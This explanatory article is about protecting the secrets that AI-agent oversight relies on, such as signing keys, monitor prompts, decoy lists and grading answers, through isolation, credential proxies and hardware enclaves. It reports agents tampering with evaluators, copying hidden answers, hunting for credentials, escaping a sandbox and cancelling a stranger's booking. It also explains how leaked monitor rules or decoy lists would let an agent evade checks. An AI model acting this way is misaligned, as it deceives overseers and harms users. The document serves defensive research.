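# Keeping oversight secrets out of reach of AI agents with shell access

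## What oversight secrets are and how an agent with a shell can reach them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to open a file or run a test, and using the results to choose its next step. Operators oversee agents by logging what they do, having another model review their actions, planting decoys that raise an alarm when touched, and testing agents before giving them real work. Many of these controls depend on the agent not knowing something, such as which files are decoys or which answers a test expects. An oversight secret is information that a control relies on and that the operator wants to keep from the agent.

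An operator can keep such a secret from a chatbot by leaving it out of the conversation, but an agent that can run commands may find it anyway. NIST, the US standards institute, warned in a post about cheating in agent evaluations that code execution opens up "many new opportunities to find unintended ways to solve evaluation tasks". The same access exposes any signing key or list of decoys stored on the same machine.

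### The machine as the agent finds it

A shell is a program that runs typed commands. An agent with shell access can read files, start programs and reach other computers over a network, roughly as a person at the keyboard can. Each running program is a process. It starts with arguments, which are short pieces of text that tell it what to work on, and environment variables, which are named settings it inherits from the program that started it. Developers often put access keys in environment variables for convenience, and every command the agent runs may then inherit them. On an ordinary Linux machine, any user can also list other users' processes and their arguments unless the administrator has restricted this.

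A process's user account determines which files it may open and which other processes it may interfere with. Two programs under the same account have little protection from each other. Some test set-ups rely on accounts alone. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting the grading of coding agents, describes a task format from the evaluation group METR that runs the scoring code in the same sandbox as the agent and separates the two by account.

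The kernel is the core of the operating system. It handles requests to open files, start processes or send data, and it enforces the limits on each account. A sandbox is a restricted environment for running an agent's code. It is often a container, which gives the code its own view of files and processes but shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so it isolates the code more strongly. A container's safety depends on its configuration, and Houlamy and colleagues note that current models can already exploit misconfigured containers. Both kinds of sandbox protect only what is kept outside them, so even a strong sandbox doesn't protect an answer file that the operator copies into it.

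### The kinds of secret

A signing key is a secret number used to mark a record or credential as genuine. Only the holder of the key can produce the mark, but anyone can verify it (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Operators sign logs so that a reader can tell whether someone has altered them. An agent with the key could write a false record that passes verification.

Software developers faced this problem before AI agents existed. SLSA, a standard for securing the process that turns source code into a finished package, requires at Build Level 3 that customer-defined build steps have no access to the key that signs the build record. Otherwise, a step could sign a record of a build that never happened. An agent's shell commands are in a similar position to those build steps, because the operator runs them without vouching for them.

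A log can still be false even if its signing key is safe. A signature covers only the entries that were submitted, so it cannot reveal omissions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with a log that an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, kept about itself. Each entry was chained to the one before so that later edits would be detectable. The experimenters injected 28 omissions and fabrications. The chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Many agents don't chain their log entries at all, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that most write to a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

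A monitor is a model that reviews an agent's actions, and the monitor prompt is its instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor in commercial use. Before the coding agent runs a shell command or takes another action with real potential for damage, the monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether to block the action. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, because they might persuade it to allow something it should block. The default monitor prompt contains more than twenty rules, including rules against disabling logs and searching credential stores for usable keys. The monitor allowed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

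An agent that had read a monitor's prompt could choose actions the rules don't cover, or disguise a forbidden action as a permitted exception. It is hard to say how much that would add to a 17% miss rate. Anthropic ships the fixed part of the prompt with the product and lets users print the default rules, so this monitor has to work even though most of its instructions are public.

A honeypot marker is whatever identifies a decoy to the defender, perhaps a list or a naming convention. A honeypot is a fake system that no legitimate user has reason to touch, and a honeytoken is the same idea applied to data. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials as the classic forms of honeytoken. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of decoys against agents, connected the alarm to a response, so that touching a decoy triggered action against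 the client that touched it. If the marker leaks, an agent can avoid the decoys, and the absence of alarms looks like good behaviour.

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) gives some idea of how much a leaked oversight secret could help an agent. It reports on Rouxii, an agent that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Given a prompt with specific clues for detecting honeypots, Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases, against 19% without the prompt. These figures show the effect of good hints, since anyone can study open-source honeypots for telltale features. With a leaked list of the actual decoys, an agent would not need to detect them at all. Such a list belongs on a separate server, as in the scheme Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed for decoy passwords, called honeywords. The password file holds real and decoy passwords together, and another server holds the record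 of which are real.

An evaluation flag is a setting, name or label that shows a run is a test. Safety tests rely on the agent behaving as it would in real use. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) draws a comparison with malware, which for decades has checked whether it is running in an analyst's sandbox and behaved harmlessly if so. Without claiming that agents are malware, the paper argues that any adaptive system that can observe its test conditions may come to behave differently under them, whether or not it has a stable goal. The test then makes the system look safer than it is.

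Hidden data means the expected answers and unreleased tests that a grader keeps for scoring. An agent that obtains it can submit the right output without solving the task. In security exercises, the hidden data is often a capture flag, a secret string that the agent must retrieve to prove that it broke in.

A leaked signing key differs from other leaked secrets because it lets the agent forge evidence about itself. A leaked monitor prompt, honeypot marker or evaluation flag lets the agent adapt its behaviour, and leaked hidden data lets it copy from that data.

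### Reading, using and inferring

Reading a secret, using it and inferring it are easily confused, but a defence against one may do nothing to prevent the others. An agent reads a secret when it obtains the secret itself.

An agent can use a secret without reading it by getting another program to act with it. Programmers have long kept the private keys they use to log in to remote machines in a small helper program, which signs login requests but never reveals the keys. Anyone who can send requests to the helper can log in as the programmer without a copy of the key. Similarly, hiding a signing key in a logging service gains an operator little if the service signs whatever the agent's processes send it. *SUDP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for letting agents act with their users' credentials, formally defines reusable authority as the ability to cause more than one operation under someone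 else's authority, by holding either the secret or anything derived from it that the outside service accepts. The protocol aims to let an agent cause the operation its user approved without ever gaining reusable authority.

Inferring a secret means working it out from other evidence. How feasible this is depends on the secret. A signing key is long and random, so context doesn't help. Whether a run is a test has only two possible answers, so a few weak clues can settle it. Hidden data lies in between. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2025 that every model it checked had tried to guess a capture flag from contextual clues on at least one of 40 security tasks, and that none had guessed right. Those models are old now, but they failed because a flag has too many possible values to guess. By contrast, Houlamy and colleagues describe a networking task in which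 the tests expected outcomes such as an error or a blocked call. An attacking agent worked these out from the task description and the grading code, so it didn't need the hidden data.

### Four routes to a secret

One project that wasn't meant to study leaks ran into all the main routes by which secrets leak. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tested a coding agent on a public set of abstract puzzle games. The names of the benchmark and the game had to stay hidden because an agent that knew them could look up solutions. The early harness kept both names out of the prompt and ran the agent in a container, but later audits showed that this was not enough.

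The audits found some secrets in the agent's environment. Comments and environment variables in the client's files contained the benchmark's name, and the program that controlled the run had started with the game's real name as an argument, which anyone who listed the processes could see. Other evaluators have found secrets in similar places. CAISI discovered that agents had come across a solution string accidentally left in a task's configuration file. Houlamy and colleagues recount a case in which a model copied the reference solution from the repository's history of past and future changes. Agents also search these places for reasons unrelated to tests. Anthropic describes one that hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials.

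A service that the agent can reach may also expose a secret. In Rodionov's harness, the game server returned the true identifier and only the client program filtered it out, so an agent that could write its own client could bypass the filter. Services can also give an agent a way out of its sandbox. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got out through an internal software repository and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

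Other secrets are already public. The container in Rodionov's early harness had internet access, and in one run the agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material for its game. Agents in several other runs tried web searches but seem to have found nothing useful. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved three of its security tasks, and o3 solved one, by looking up published walkthroughs. Cutting off the network only partly helps, because a model may remember published answers from its training. When Houlamy and colleagues had an agent try to cheat their own grader, 64 of 307 completed attempts passed without solving the task, and 12 of those used only public answers.

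Rodionov then removed the names from files, process arguments, environment variables and every service the agent could see, and blocked general internet access. The agent could still see the content of the task. The follow-up study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), concedes that a model could still recognise a game from its observations alone, particularly since some of the models came out after the games did. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which describes a set-up that replaces each private task name with a random alias, acknowledges the same problem. Aonzo and colleagues list other giveaways, including the structure of a prompt, the layout of the file system and the timing of responses.

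### One coding task, three sets of secrets

Houlamy and colleagues use an ordinary task from a public benchmark as their running example. The agent must extend a small scripting language so that a program can take every second letter of a text, turning "abcdef" into "ace". The grader holds the expected value "ace". We also assume that the operator runs a monitor and a signed log, which the published task does not include. The table shows what the grader, monitor and log might each hold and where a careless or a careful operator might keep it.

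| Component | What it holds | Within the agent's reach | Out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | The expected value "ace"; unreleased tests; the random seed for generating test inputs | A test file in the workspace, or a later version in the repository's history | A separate process outside every environment where the agent's code runs |
| Monitor | Its prompt; the list of decoy files | A settings file in the sandbox, or an argument of a process the agent can list | A service elsewhere that receives the agent's actions and returns only a decision |
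| Logging service | The signing key; the log; a run label that shows this is a test | An environment variable, or a log file that the agent's account can write to | A separate machine that records requests as they pass through |

Published systems protect grading material in different ways. *sudo L7* (2026), a coding benchmark, copies the grading rubric into the container only after the agent's turn has ended. *UserSWE* (2026) keeps the reference solution, the tests and the acceptance list outside the agent's workspace while the agent works, and restricts the agent's tools so that the agent cannot reach this material indirectly. Houlamy and colleagues go further and never let the expected answers enter any environment that runs the agent's code, even during grading. In their design, the agent's requests to its model provider pass through a credential proxy, a relay that adds the access credential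 on the way. The proxy also records these requests in a log that the agent cannot alter.

Even so, an attacking agent found the answer to one chess task that they had converted to their design. The answer file was where it should have been, but a comment in the grading code also stated the expected move, and the agent had permission to read that code.

### Four views and three questions

People who work on this problem favour different approaches. Some prefer isolation and would keep every secret in a separate account, container or machine where the agent's code cannot run. Some prefer hardware and would put keys and sensitive programs in dedicated key stores or in enclaves, which are encrypted regions of a processor that even the machine's administrator cannot open. Others would design oversight that remains effective even when the agent knows how it works, so that few secrets need protecting.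 Still others would train and instruct the agent not to look for secrets, and watch for signs that it does.

How much weight each view deserves depends on whether agents look for hidden information without being asked, whether the boundaries around a secret hold against an agent that tries to cross them, and whether anyone can build tests and decoys that a capable agent does not recognise.

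## The case for isolation: keeping secrets where the agent's code cannot run

An agent can't find a secret that never enters its environment. Security engineers like this approach because it works without predicting what the agent will do. A monitor prompt on another machine stays out of reach whether the agent is trying to cheat or is following instructions planted in a web page. Training might make an agent less likely to search for the prompt, but the operator would then depend on how the agent behaves in situations nobody has tested.

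### Confinement and least privilege

The idea is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to run an untrusted program on private data and be sure that it leaked nothing. He pointed out some routes that are easy to overlook, such as the bill the program's owner sends to the customer, or the program's effect on how busy the computer is. Because the program already held the private data, the operator had to close every path out. Most oversight secrets pose an easier problem, because the agent doesn't need to hold them.

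Two years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles that engineers still cite. Least privilege means a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to a protected resource. An agent extending a scripting language needs the source code and a way to run it. It doesn't need the expected answers or the list of decoys, so under least privilege it has no access to them.

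Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why a well-trained model is a poor substitute for such a check. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure, and engineers try to keep it small and predictable. A model that decides what to allow becomes part of that base, but nobody can prove that it will always enforce the rules. If a model correctly denied access 99% of the time and each attempt were independent, an agent that made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real failures aren't independent, and an attacker can search for the inputs that cause them.

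*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by many of the same researchers, concludes that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the rules outside it, much as an operating system does with an ordinary program. The argument is meant to hold whether a forbidden action results from outside manipulation, a mistake or the model's own misaligned objectives. The last case matters most for oversight secrets, which must stay hidden from the agent itself. However, the paper's eleven case studies are all attacks by outsiders, so they support the argument about misaligned objectives only indirectly.

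In one of those cases, instructions hidden in a code file could lead Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to read access keys from a settings file and send them out through a command that the product had mistakenly exempted from human approval. An attacker didn't have to break through any boundary around the keys, because the agent could already read them.

Rules outside the model are also easier to improve. If an operator removes a permission and the enforcement works, everything that was forbidden before stays forbidden. Retraining a model to fix one behaviour, by contrast, may alter another.

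Many existing agents don't have this separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examined four popular open-source agents and found that all four enforced file access and processed input at the same privilege level. Some also include security guidance in their configuration files, but this is only text the model reads, and later text can override it.

### Why the same user account offers little protection

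A developer usually starts a coding agent from a terminal, and the agent then runs with the developer's permissions, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns. Merikan (2026), in *You better put your Agent in a Sandbox*, suggests asking an agent to list the credentials it can find, without printing them. The agent usually names a few common places, but it can access nearly everything on the computer.

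If the developer's tools need a key, the developer's account must be able to read it, and so can the agent, which uses the same account. Encrypting the key doesn't solve this, because the tools then need access to whatever decrypts it. On many systems, a program can also inspect the memory of other programs running under the same account.

Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy*, the documentation for a tool that keeps credentials away from agents, says that a permission boundary between users and themselves "would be theater". The tool relies instead on restrictions that the operating system applies to the agent's process. These are the main exception to the rule that a program can access whatever its user can. Linux and macOS both let the program that launches a process take away rights that the user's account still has.

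Infisical's sandbox lets the agent read almost everything except a list of places where credentials are usually stored, such as the folders for cloud and remote-login keys. It also removes environment variables whose names suggest they hold secrets, and it normally blocks every network connection except the one to its proxy. Blocking known locations works well for ordinary credentials, but it would not protect a list of decoys that an operator had saved in an ordinary folder under an ordinary name. Anyone who uses such a tool for oversight secrets therefore has to add those secrets' locations by hand.

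The protection also varies by platform. On some Linux machines, the tool can't give the agent a private network and uses a shared one instead, with a warning. A program that ignores the proxy settings can then connect directly to the internet. The tool has no sandbox on Windows and won't start there unless the user turns sandboxing off.

### The ladder of boundaries

With a stronger boundary, the agent's code and the secret share less of the underlying system. The operator still has to trust something at each level of isolation, but what they have to trust changes from one level to the next.

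| Boundary | What the agent's code and the secret still share | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Same user account | Everything the account can open | The agent, or the extra limits on its process |
| Separate accounts | The kernel, the file system and often the list of processes | The kernel, the file permissions and every program with administrator rights |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel and the container's configuration |
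| MicroVM | The physical machine | The hypervisor, the processor and any service on the host that the sandbox can reach |
| Separate machine | A network connection | The services that respond over that connection, and whoever runs the other machine |

Separate user accounts are the easiest real boundary to set up. The operator stores the secret in a file that only one account can read and runs the agent under another, so the kernel blocks the agent's attempts to open the file. This works only while the agent lacks administrator rights, which people often grant so that it can install software.

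A container's weak point is the kernel it shares with the host. Kernels are large, and a single exploitable flaw may be enough for code to escape. Docker, which popularised containers, now argues that they were suited to cases where developers knew what code was inside, and that coding agents don't fit this model.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of only the virtual machine, and would still have to get past the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on the host. *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* (Sekaran and Selajev) gives the separate kernel as the main difference between Docker's agent sandboxes and its containers. The stronger isolation now adds little start-up time. Pillar Security, a vendor that sorted 14 agent sandboxes into tiers, lists a start-up time of about 90 milliseconds for one container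 product and about 150 for one based on microVMs. Its tiers place gVisor between containers and microVMs. gVisor handles most of a container's requests itself before they reach the host's kernel, so the operator has to trust that gVisor works correctly.

Khan (2026), in *Your AI Coding Agent Can't Steal What It Never Had*, checked Docker's microVM sandbox after an agent had used it to repair a broken deployment. The sandbox exposed only one project folder and its own 13 processes, and it had no route to the services running on the laptop. But the network filter checked only the destination's name for web traffic, so the sandbox could open connections to unexpected ports on an approved host. The filter did not cover name lookups. If a user chose their home folder as the project, the agent could read and change everything in it.

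If the agent and the secret are on separate machines, they need to share only a connection. The operator can separate them by moving either one. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a service that runs agents in microVMs on machines that Docker manages, away from the developer's laptop. The operator can also leave the agent where it is and move the secret, for example to a monitor that runs on its own server.

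A related choice is where to run the harness. If it runs inside the sandbox, the agent's commands run alongside whatever it holds. *LLMs Behind Bars*, a set of slides from the code-review company CodeRabbit, describes a design in which the harness stays outside and sends commands into the sandbox one at a time. The company starts 500,000 sandboxes a day, each in about 700 milliseconds, so the design is practical at scale. Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) presents similar prototypes for Claude Code, Codex and Pi, in which every command runs in a Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and hosts the user allows. Keeping the harness outside suits oversight secrets because the harness often handles the log and the monitor's settings.

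A boundary also has to cover shared services. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the July 2026 break-out at OpenAI partly to a package service that could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. The sandboxes blocked direct connections but not this indirect route, so they did not provide what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation.

### One request through a credential proxy

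Agents often need to use services that require a credential. A credential proxy lets them do so without holding it. ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial from a company that makes software for running agents, uses the example of an agent that needs a fact from a private wiki. The wiki responds only to requests that carry a valid token. If the operator put that token in the agent's environment, a malicious line on a wiki page could persuade the agent to send it to a stranger. The tutorial therefore runs the agent's commands in one container and the proxy in another. A request then goes through these steps:

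1. Before the agent starts, a program on the host fetches the token from a secret store and gives it to the proxy. The agent's container receives neither the token nor its name.
2. The agent requests a wiki page in the ordinary way, without a token. A network setting in its container sends the request to the proxy.
3. The request carries a temporary pass that admits it to the proxy. The wiki would not accept this pass.
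4. The proxy finds the wiki on its list of approved hosts, adds the real token to the request and forwards it.
5. The wiki checks the token and returns the page, which the proxy passes back to the agent.

The agent now has the fact it needed, and nothing in its container reveals the token, so even an agent with complete control of the container would not have the token.

Encrypted connections complicate step 4, because a proxy can't add a token to a request it can't read. Infisical's proxy ends the agent's encrypted connection itself, adds the credential, and sends the request on. The agent's tools must therefore accept certificates that the proxy issues. The key that signs those certificates is one more secret to protect, and Infisical keeps it outside the sandbox.

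Some programs won't run unless they find a credential, so many proxies supply a dummy one and replace it with the real one in outgoing requests. The open-source microVM tool microsandbox works this way.

These proxies mainly protect users' accounts, but they also help with oversight by recording requests, as in the grading system of Houlamy and colleagues. If the user asks for a log of individual requests, Infisical's proxy can record whether it added a credential to each one, passed it through or blocked it.

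### Signing without handing over the key

Adding a token works when the credential is a fixed piece of text. Some services require a new signature on each request, which only the holder of a signing key can produce. Prem AI describes a proxy that removes a placeholder signature from the agent's request and re-signs the request with the real key.

A signing service keeps the key that signs logs and test results out of the agent's reach. It runs under its own account or on its own machine, receives a record and returns a signature. Many organisations keep the key in special hardware, but the separation doesn't require it, and who writes the record matters more.

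SLSA's Build Level 3 protects both the signing key and the provenance record. A build platform runs instructions that its customers wrote and issues a signed provenance record of what it built and how. The platform must keep the signing key away from the customers' steps and store it in a suitable secure system that only the build service's own account can use. It must also generate or verify the record's contents itself, except for a few fields such as the fingerprints of the finished files, so a hostile build step can't get a signature on a false account of how the build ran.

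The rule applies to agents in much the same way. In the scripting-language task, an operator might want a signed record that the agent's solution passed. If the agent's environment could submit the words "all tests passed" for signature, the record would not show that the tests had passed. Under a rule like SLSA's, the agent would hand over only its code. The grader would run the tests outside that environment and record the result and a fingerprint of the code, and the signing service would accept records only from the grader.

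A sandbox also needs to keep the agent from using the helper program that holds a developer's remote-login keys. Infisical's sandbox removes the helper's address from the agent's environment, but Khan noticed a process in Docker's sandbox that forwarded requests to such a helper. The microVM kept the key files out, but this forwarding may still let the agent use any keys the helper has loaded.

### Misusing a credential the agent cannot read

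An agent can still do harm through a proxy or signing service, using a credential it never sees. In ZenML's demonstration, the proxy adds the wiki token to any request for the wiki, so the agent can delete a page if the token permits it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues more broadly that least privilege limits what an agent can do but doesn't check whether a permitted action suits the task.

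The Coalition for Secure AI, citing ABC Australia, reports that in August 2026 a consumer agent built on Claude cancelled a stranger's gym reservation without being told to. The agent didn't need a stolen secret, because the booking service never checked whether the person making a request owned the reservation. Hiding the user's credential from the agent would therefore not have helped.

Engineers respond by reducing what the credential can do, and they can start with narrow permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project. The agent should be able to open that issue and comment on it, but have no other access to the project or the user's account. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), a tool called nono gives each tool call its own limited authority instead of permissions that last the whole session.

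Short-lived credentials limit the damage if one is stolen. wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures* notes that a stolen long-lived credential remains a problem after the sandbox is gone. Infisical's proxy can obtain a temporary credential when a request first needs it and revoke it when the agent exits normally. Prem AI says its system can revoke a credential within milliseconds during a session if the traffic looks suspicious.

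The proxy can also check each request before adding anything to it. ZenML recommends restricting the paths and methods that requests can use (the method is the part of a web request that distinguishes reading from changing). *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026) reproduces a policy for NVIDIA's OpenShell that lets one program read from GitHub's programming interface but not write to it, and blocks everything it doesn't list.

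These measures help most when somebody knows in advance what the task requires, which is often not the case. If the user in the earlier example next asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, and by then the agent has read text from strangers that might influence the change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists reliably translating a user's request into precise permissions as an open research problem. A monitor can judge whether an action fits the task, but that brings back a component that is only probably right.

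The difficulty is much smaller for oversight secrets. An agent has no legitimate reason to read the expected answers or sign its own test results, so no task should give it permission to do either. But the services that use these secrets still send replies, which can leak information about them. For example, a detailed error message from a grader might contain the expected value. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires a check on responses for this reason, and a grader that returns only a pass or a fail leaves much less to check.

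### An experiment with a locked evaluator

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured the effect of keeping the scoring code inside the agent's workspace rather than outside it. They gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Each workspace held training code, evaluation code and the data. The agents could propose changes to any file to improve the score, and their instructions didn't mention tampering.

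Atinafu and Cohen tested two protections, separately and together. The first, locking the evaluator, computed the score with an untouched copy of the evaluation code from outside the workspace. The second, denying test data, blocked the training code from opening the files that held the test examples and answers. Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks, with 120 runs per condition for each of two models, and then let agents act naturally, with 240 per condition for each model.

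| Condition | Scripted tampering with the score | Scripted use of test data | Natural runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Always succeeded | Always succeeded | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | Never succeeded | Always succeeded | 0% |
| Test data denied | Always succeeded | Never succeeded | 50% |
| Both protections | Never succeeded | Never succeeded | 0% |

The scripted attacks show that the two protections safeguard different things. If an operator locks the evaluator but leaves the answers readable, the scoring code is protected but the hidden data is exposed.

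In the natural runs, agents tried to change the evaluation code about half the time. The paper counts any edit to that code as an attempt, so the figure may include clumsy edits as well as efforts to cheat. The figure also pools equal numbers of runs from two agent designs, so a rate of exactly half could mean that one design tampered every time and the other never did. The models were TinyLlama, with about 1 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, both tiny and outdated by late-2026 standards. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a current agent would tamper.

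The effect of locking doesn't depend on the model in the same way. Editing the workspace copy can't change a score computed from another copy, so the success of such edits fell to zero almost by design. A more capable agent would have to reach the outside copy to change the score, and Atinafu and Cohen excluded such escapes from the study. They recorded no attempts to use test data in the natural runs, but their logging could miss files that an agent's code opened through a second program. They recommend enforcing these limits in the operating system in future.

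Locking the evaluator increased the median running time of the natural runs by roughly 25 to 31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute most of the difference to the natural agents' repeated evaluations, each of which required extra trusted checks. Scoring the work once, after the agent has finished, might therefore add much less time, though the study didn't test this.

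### What current tools provide

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), from Kudelski Security, compares four tools whose boundaries differ in strength: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox give each sandbox its own kernel. On Linux, nono restricts the agent's process with a kernel feature called Landlock, and the limits last as long as the process does. OpenShell combines Landlock with a filter on the requests a program may make to the kernel, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent*. An operator can change OpenShell's network rules while the agent is working, but its file and process rules are fixed from the start.

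Independent tests of such tools are scarce. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a trial from September 2026 that used a fake application with a settings file full of access keys. The company tried six kinds of attack on nono, on Claude Code's built-in sandbox, and on two sandboxes of its own, so the trial wasn't fully independent. None of the four blocked every attack, though the company judged each better than no sandbox.

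Many agents run without a sandbox. IT Brief New Zealand reports, citing research by the security firm NCC Group, that some coding agents leave sandboxing off by default and that the graphical and command-line versions of one product may have different protections.

Kingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, thinks off-the-shelf tools may be enough for coding on a developer's own machine, but recommends several nested layers of isolation, with monitoring throughout, for tests of an agent's hacking ability. If all the layers run on one host, whoever controls that host can still read the secrets and change the rules. *Airlock* (2026) addresses this by moving the software that enforces the rules into a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects from the host, so the rules and the log should survive even if an agent takes over the host's operating system.

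## The case for hardware: enclaves, key stores and attestation

Separate accounts, containers and virtual machines all fail if the agent takes control of the kernel or hypervisor that enforces them, or gains administrator rights over it. Moving the secret to another machine makes the secret harder to reach, but that machine also has a kernel and administrators. An agent that manages servers for its operator may already have credentials for that machine.

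People who favour hardware want a chip to enforce the boundary, so that the secret stays safe even if the agent controls the operating system. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, argues that software isn't enough because if one kernel module isolates a process, another can switch the isolation off. The paper's design is meant to hide model weights and users' data from whoever runs the servers, and it assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the protected region. An agent that had taken over the host would have the same control, so much of the design also applies to oversight secrets.

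### Key stores

A hardware key store is a device that holds signing keys and does the signing itself. It may be a smart card, a security chip on a computer's main board (a TPM), or a dedicated machine that serves a whole organisation. A program sends the device some data and the label of a key, and gets back a signature but never the key itself.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) applies hardware key stores to agents that sign code changes, certify documents and log in to remote machines. The device generates each key internally, so the key never enters the computer's ordinary memory. An agent that escapes its sandbox or copies that memory won't find the key. Operators can also import existing keys, but the guarantee is then weaker because earlier copies may still exist. The design was tested on a software imitation of a key store and then on one real TPM.

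A key store also limits the damage after a break-in. An agent that has copied a signing key can forge records from any computer until someone notices and replaces the key. If the agent can only send requests to a key store, it can forge records only while it has access to the store, and the operator can log its requests and revoke that access.

This doesn't help with a monitor prompt. The monitor has to read its prompt to follow it, so the prompt must be in some program's memory, and protecting it means protecting that program while it runs.

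### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operating system and the hypervisor never hold. Debugging tools don't work inside it, so an administrator can't pause the program and inspect it. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave loaded.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the attestation procedure. When the enclave loads a program, the hardware computes a measurement, *m*. This is a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. The program can later request an attestation document containing *m* and a value that the program supplies. In the paper's system, that value is *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the user's input and *r* is the response. The hardware platform signs the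 document with a key that traces back to the manufacturer or the cloud provider.

Anyone who receives the document can check that the signature is valid, that *m* matches the measurement of the program they expected, and that *d* matches the input and response they saw. Jin and colleagues altered the program's code in 10 trials, the document in 100 and the response in another 100, and the checks caught every change.

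*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the evidence from these checks depends on how well the enclave works, whether the list of approved measurements is current, and how far one trusts the vendor's attestation service.

### Releasing a monitor's secrets to the monitor alone

Suppose the agent from the scripting-language task runs on the same server as its monitor. The operator wants to keep the monitor prompt and signing key from the agent even if the agent gains administrator rights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how to release the key to encrypted model weights, and the same method works here:

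1. The operator builds the monitor program without its prompt or any keys, and records its measurement. The program file isn't secret, and anyone who obtained it could extract whatever it contained.
2. The operator encrypts the prompt and stores it on the server. The key that decrypts it goes to a key service on another machine, with a policy of releasing it only to an enclave with the recorded measurement.
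3. The monitor starts in its enclave and generates a temporary pair of keys. It requests an attestation document that includes the public key and sends the document to the key service.
4. The key service checks the signature and the measurement. It then encrypts the prompt's key so that only the holder of the temporary private key can open it, and sends it back.
5. The monitor decrypts its prompt. It also generates a signing key inside the enclave and publishes the matching public key in a second attestation document, so that readers of the log can verify its signatures.
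6. When the agent wants to run a command, the monitor reads the command, decides whether to allow it, and signs a record of both.

An agent with full control of the server would find the prompt and memory encrypted and couldn't decrypt them. If it started an altered monitor that prints the prompt, that monitor's measurement would be different, so the key service would not release the key.

However, the agent controls the machine that runs both the monitor and the commands, so it could still switch the monitor off or run commands without its approval. The enclave protects the prompt and the signing key, but it can't stop the server from running unapproved commands. The operator therefore needs to enforce the approval requirement somewhere the agent can't reach. One option is a credential proxy on another machine that adds credentials only to requests with a fresh, signed approval.

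The key service is now the most sensitive part of the system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever can edit its policy can in effect decrypt the secret, so one compromised cloud administrator account may be enough to expose it. An agent with such an account wouldn't need to attack the enclave. The operator can move the key service out of the cloud account or into its own enclave, though both take careful engineering. They also suggest logging every use of the service and, for especially risky models, keeping it offline until someone needs it. Keeping it offline would suit a monitor, which needs the key to its prompt only when it starts.

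The policy also has to change over time. If it still approves an old version of the monitor that has a security flaw, an attacker can run that version and receive the prompt without violating the policy.

Someone who controls the build process could add a leak before anyone takes a measurement, a particular concern if the operator's coding agents also maintain the monitor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that gives identical results each time, so a second party can rebuild the program from its source and compare the results.

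### Virtual machines, GPUs and the cost

Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, had little memory and needed specially written software. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes the move to confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole virtual machine and run ordinary programs. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The large cloud providers rent out these machines. Confidential virtual machines are easier to use than early enclaves, but they put an entire operating system inside the protected boundary, and a flaw in any part of it could expose the secret.

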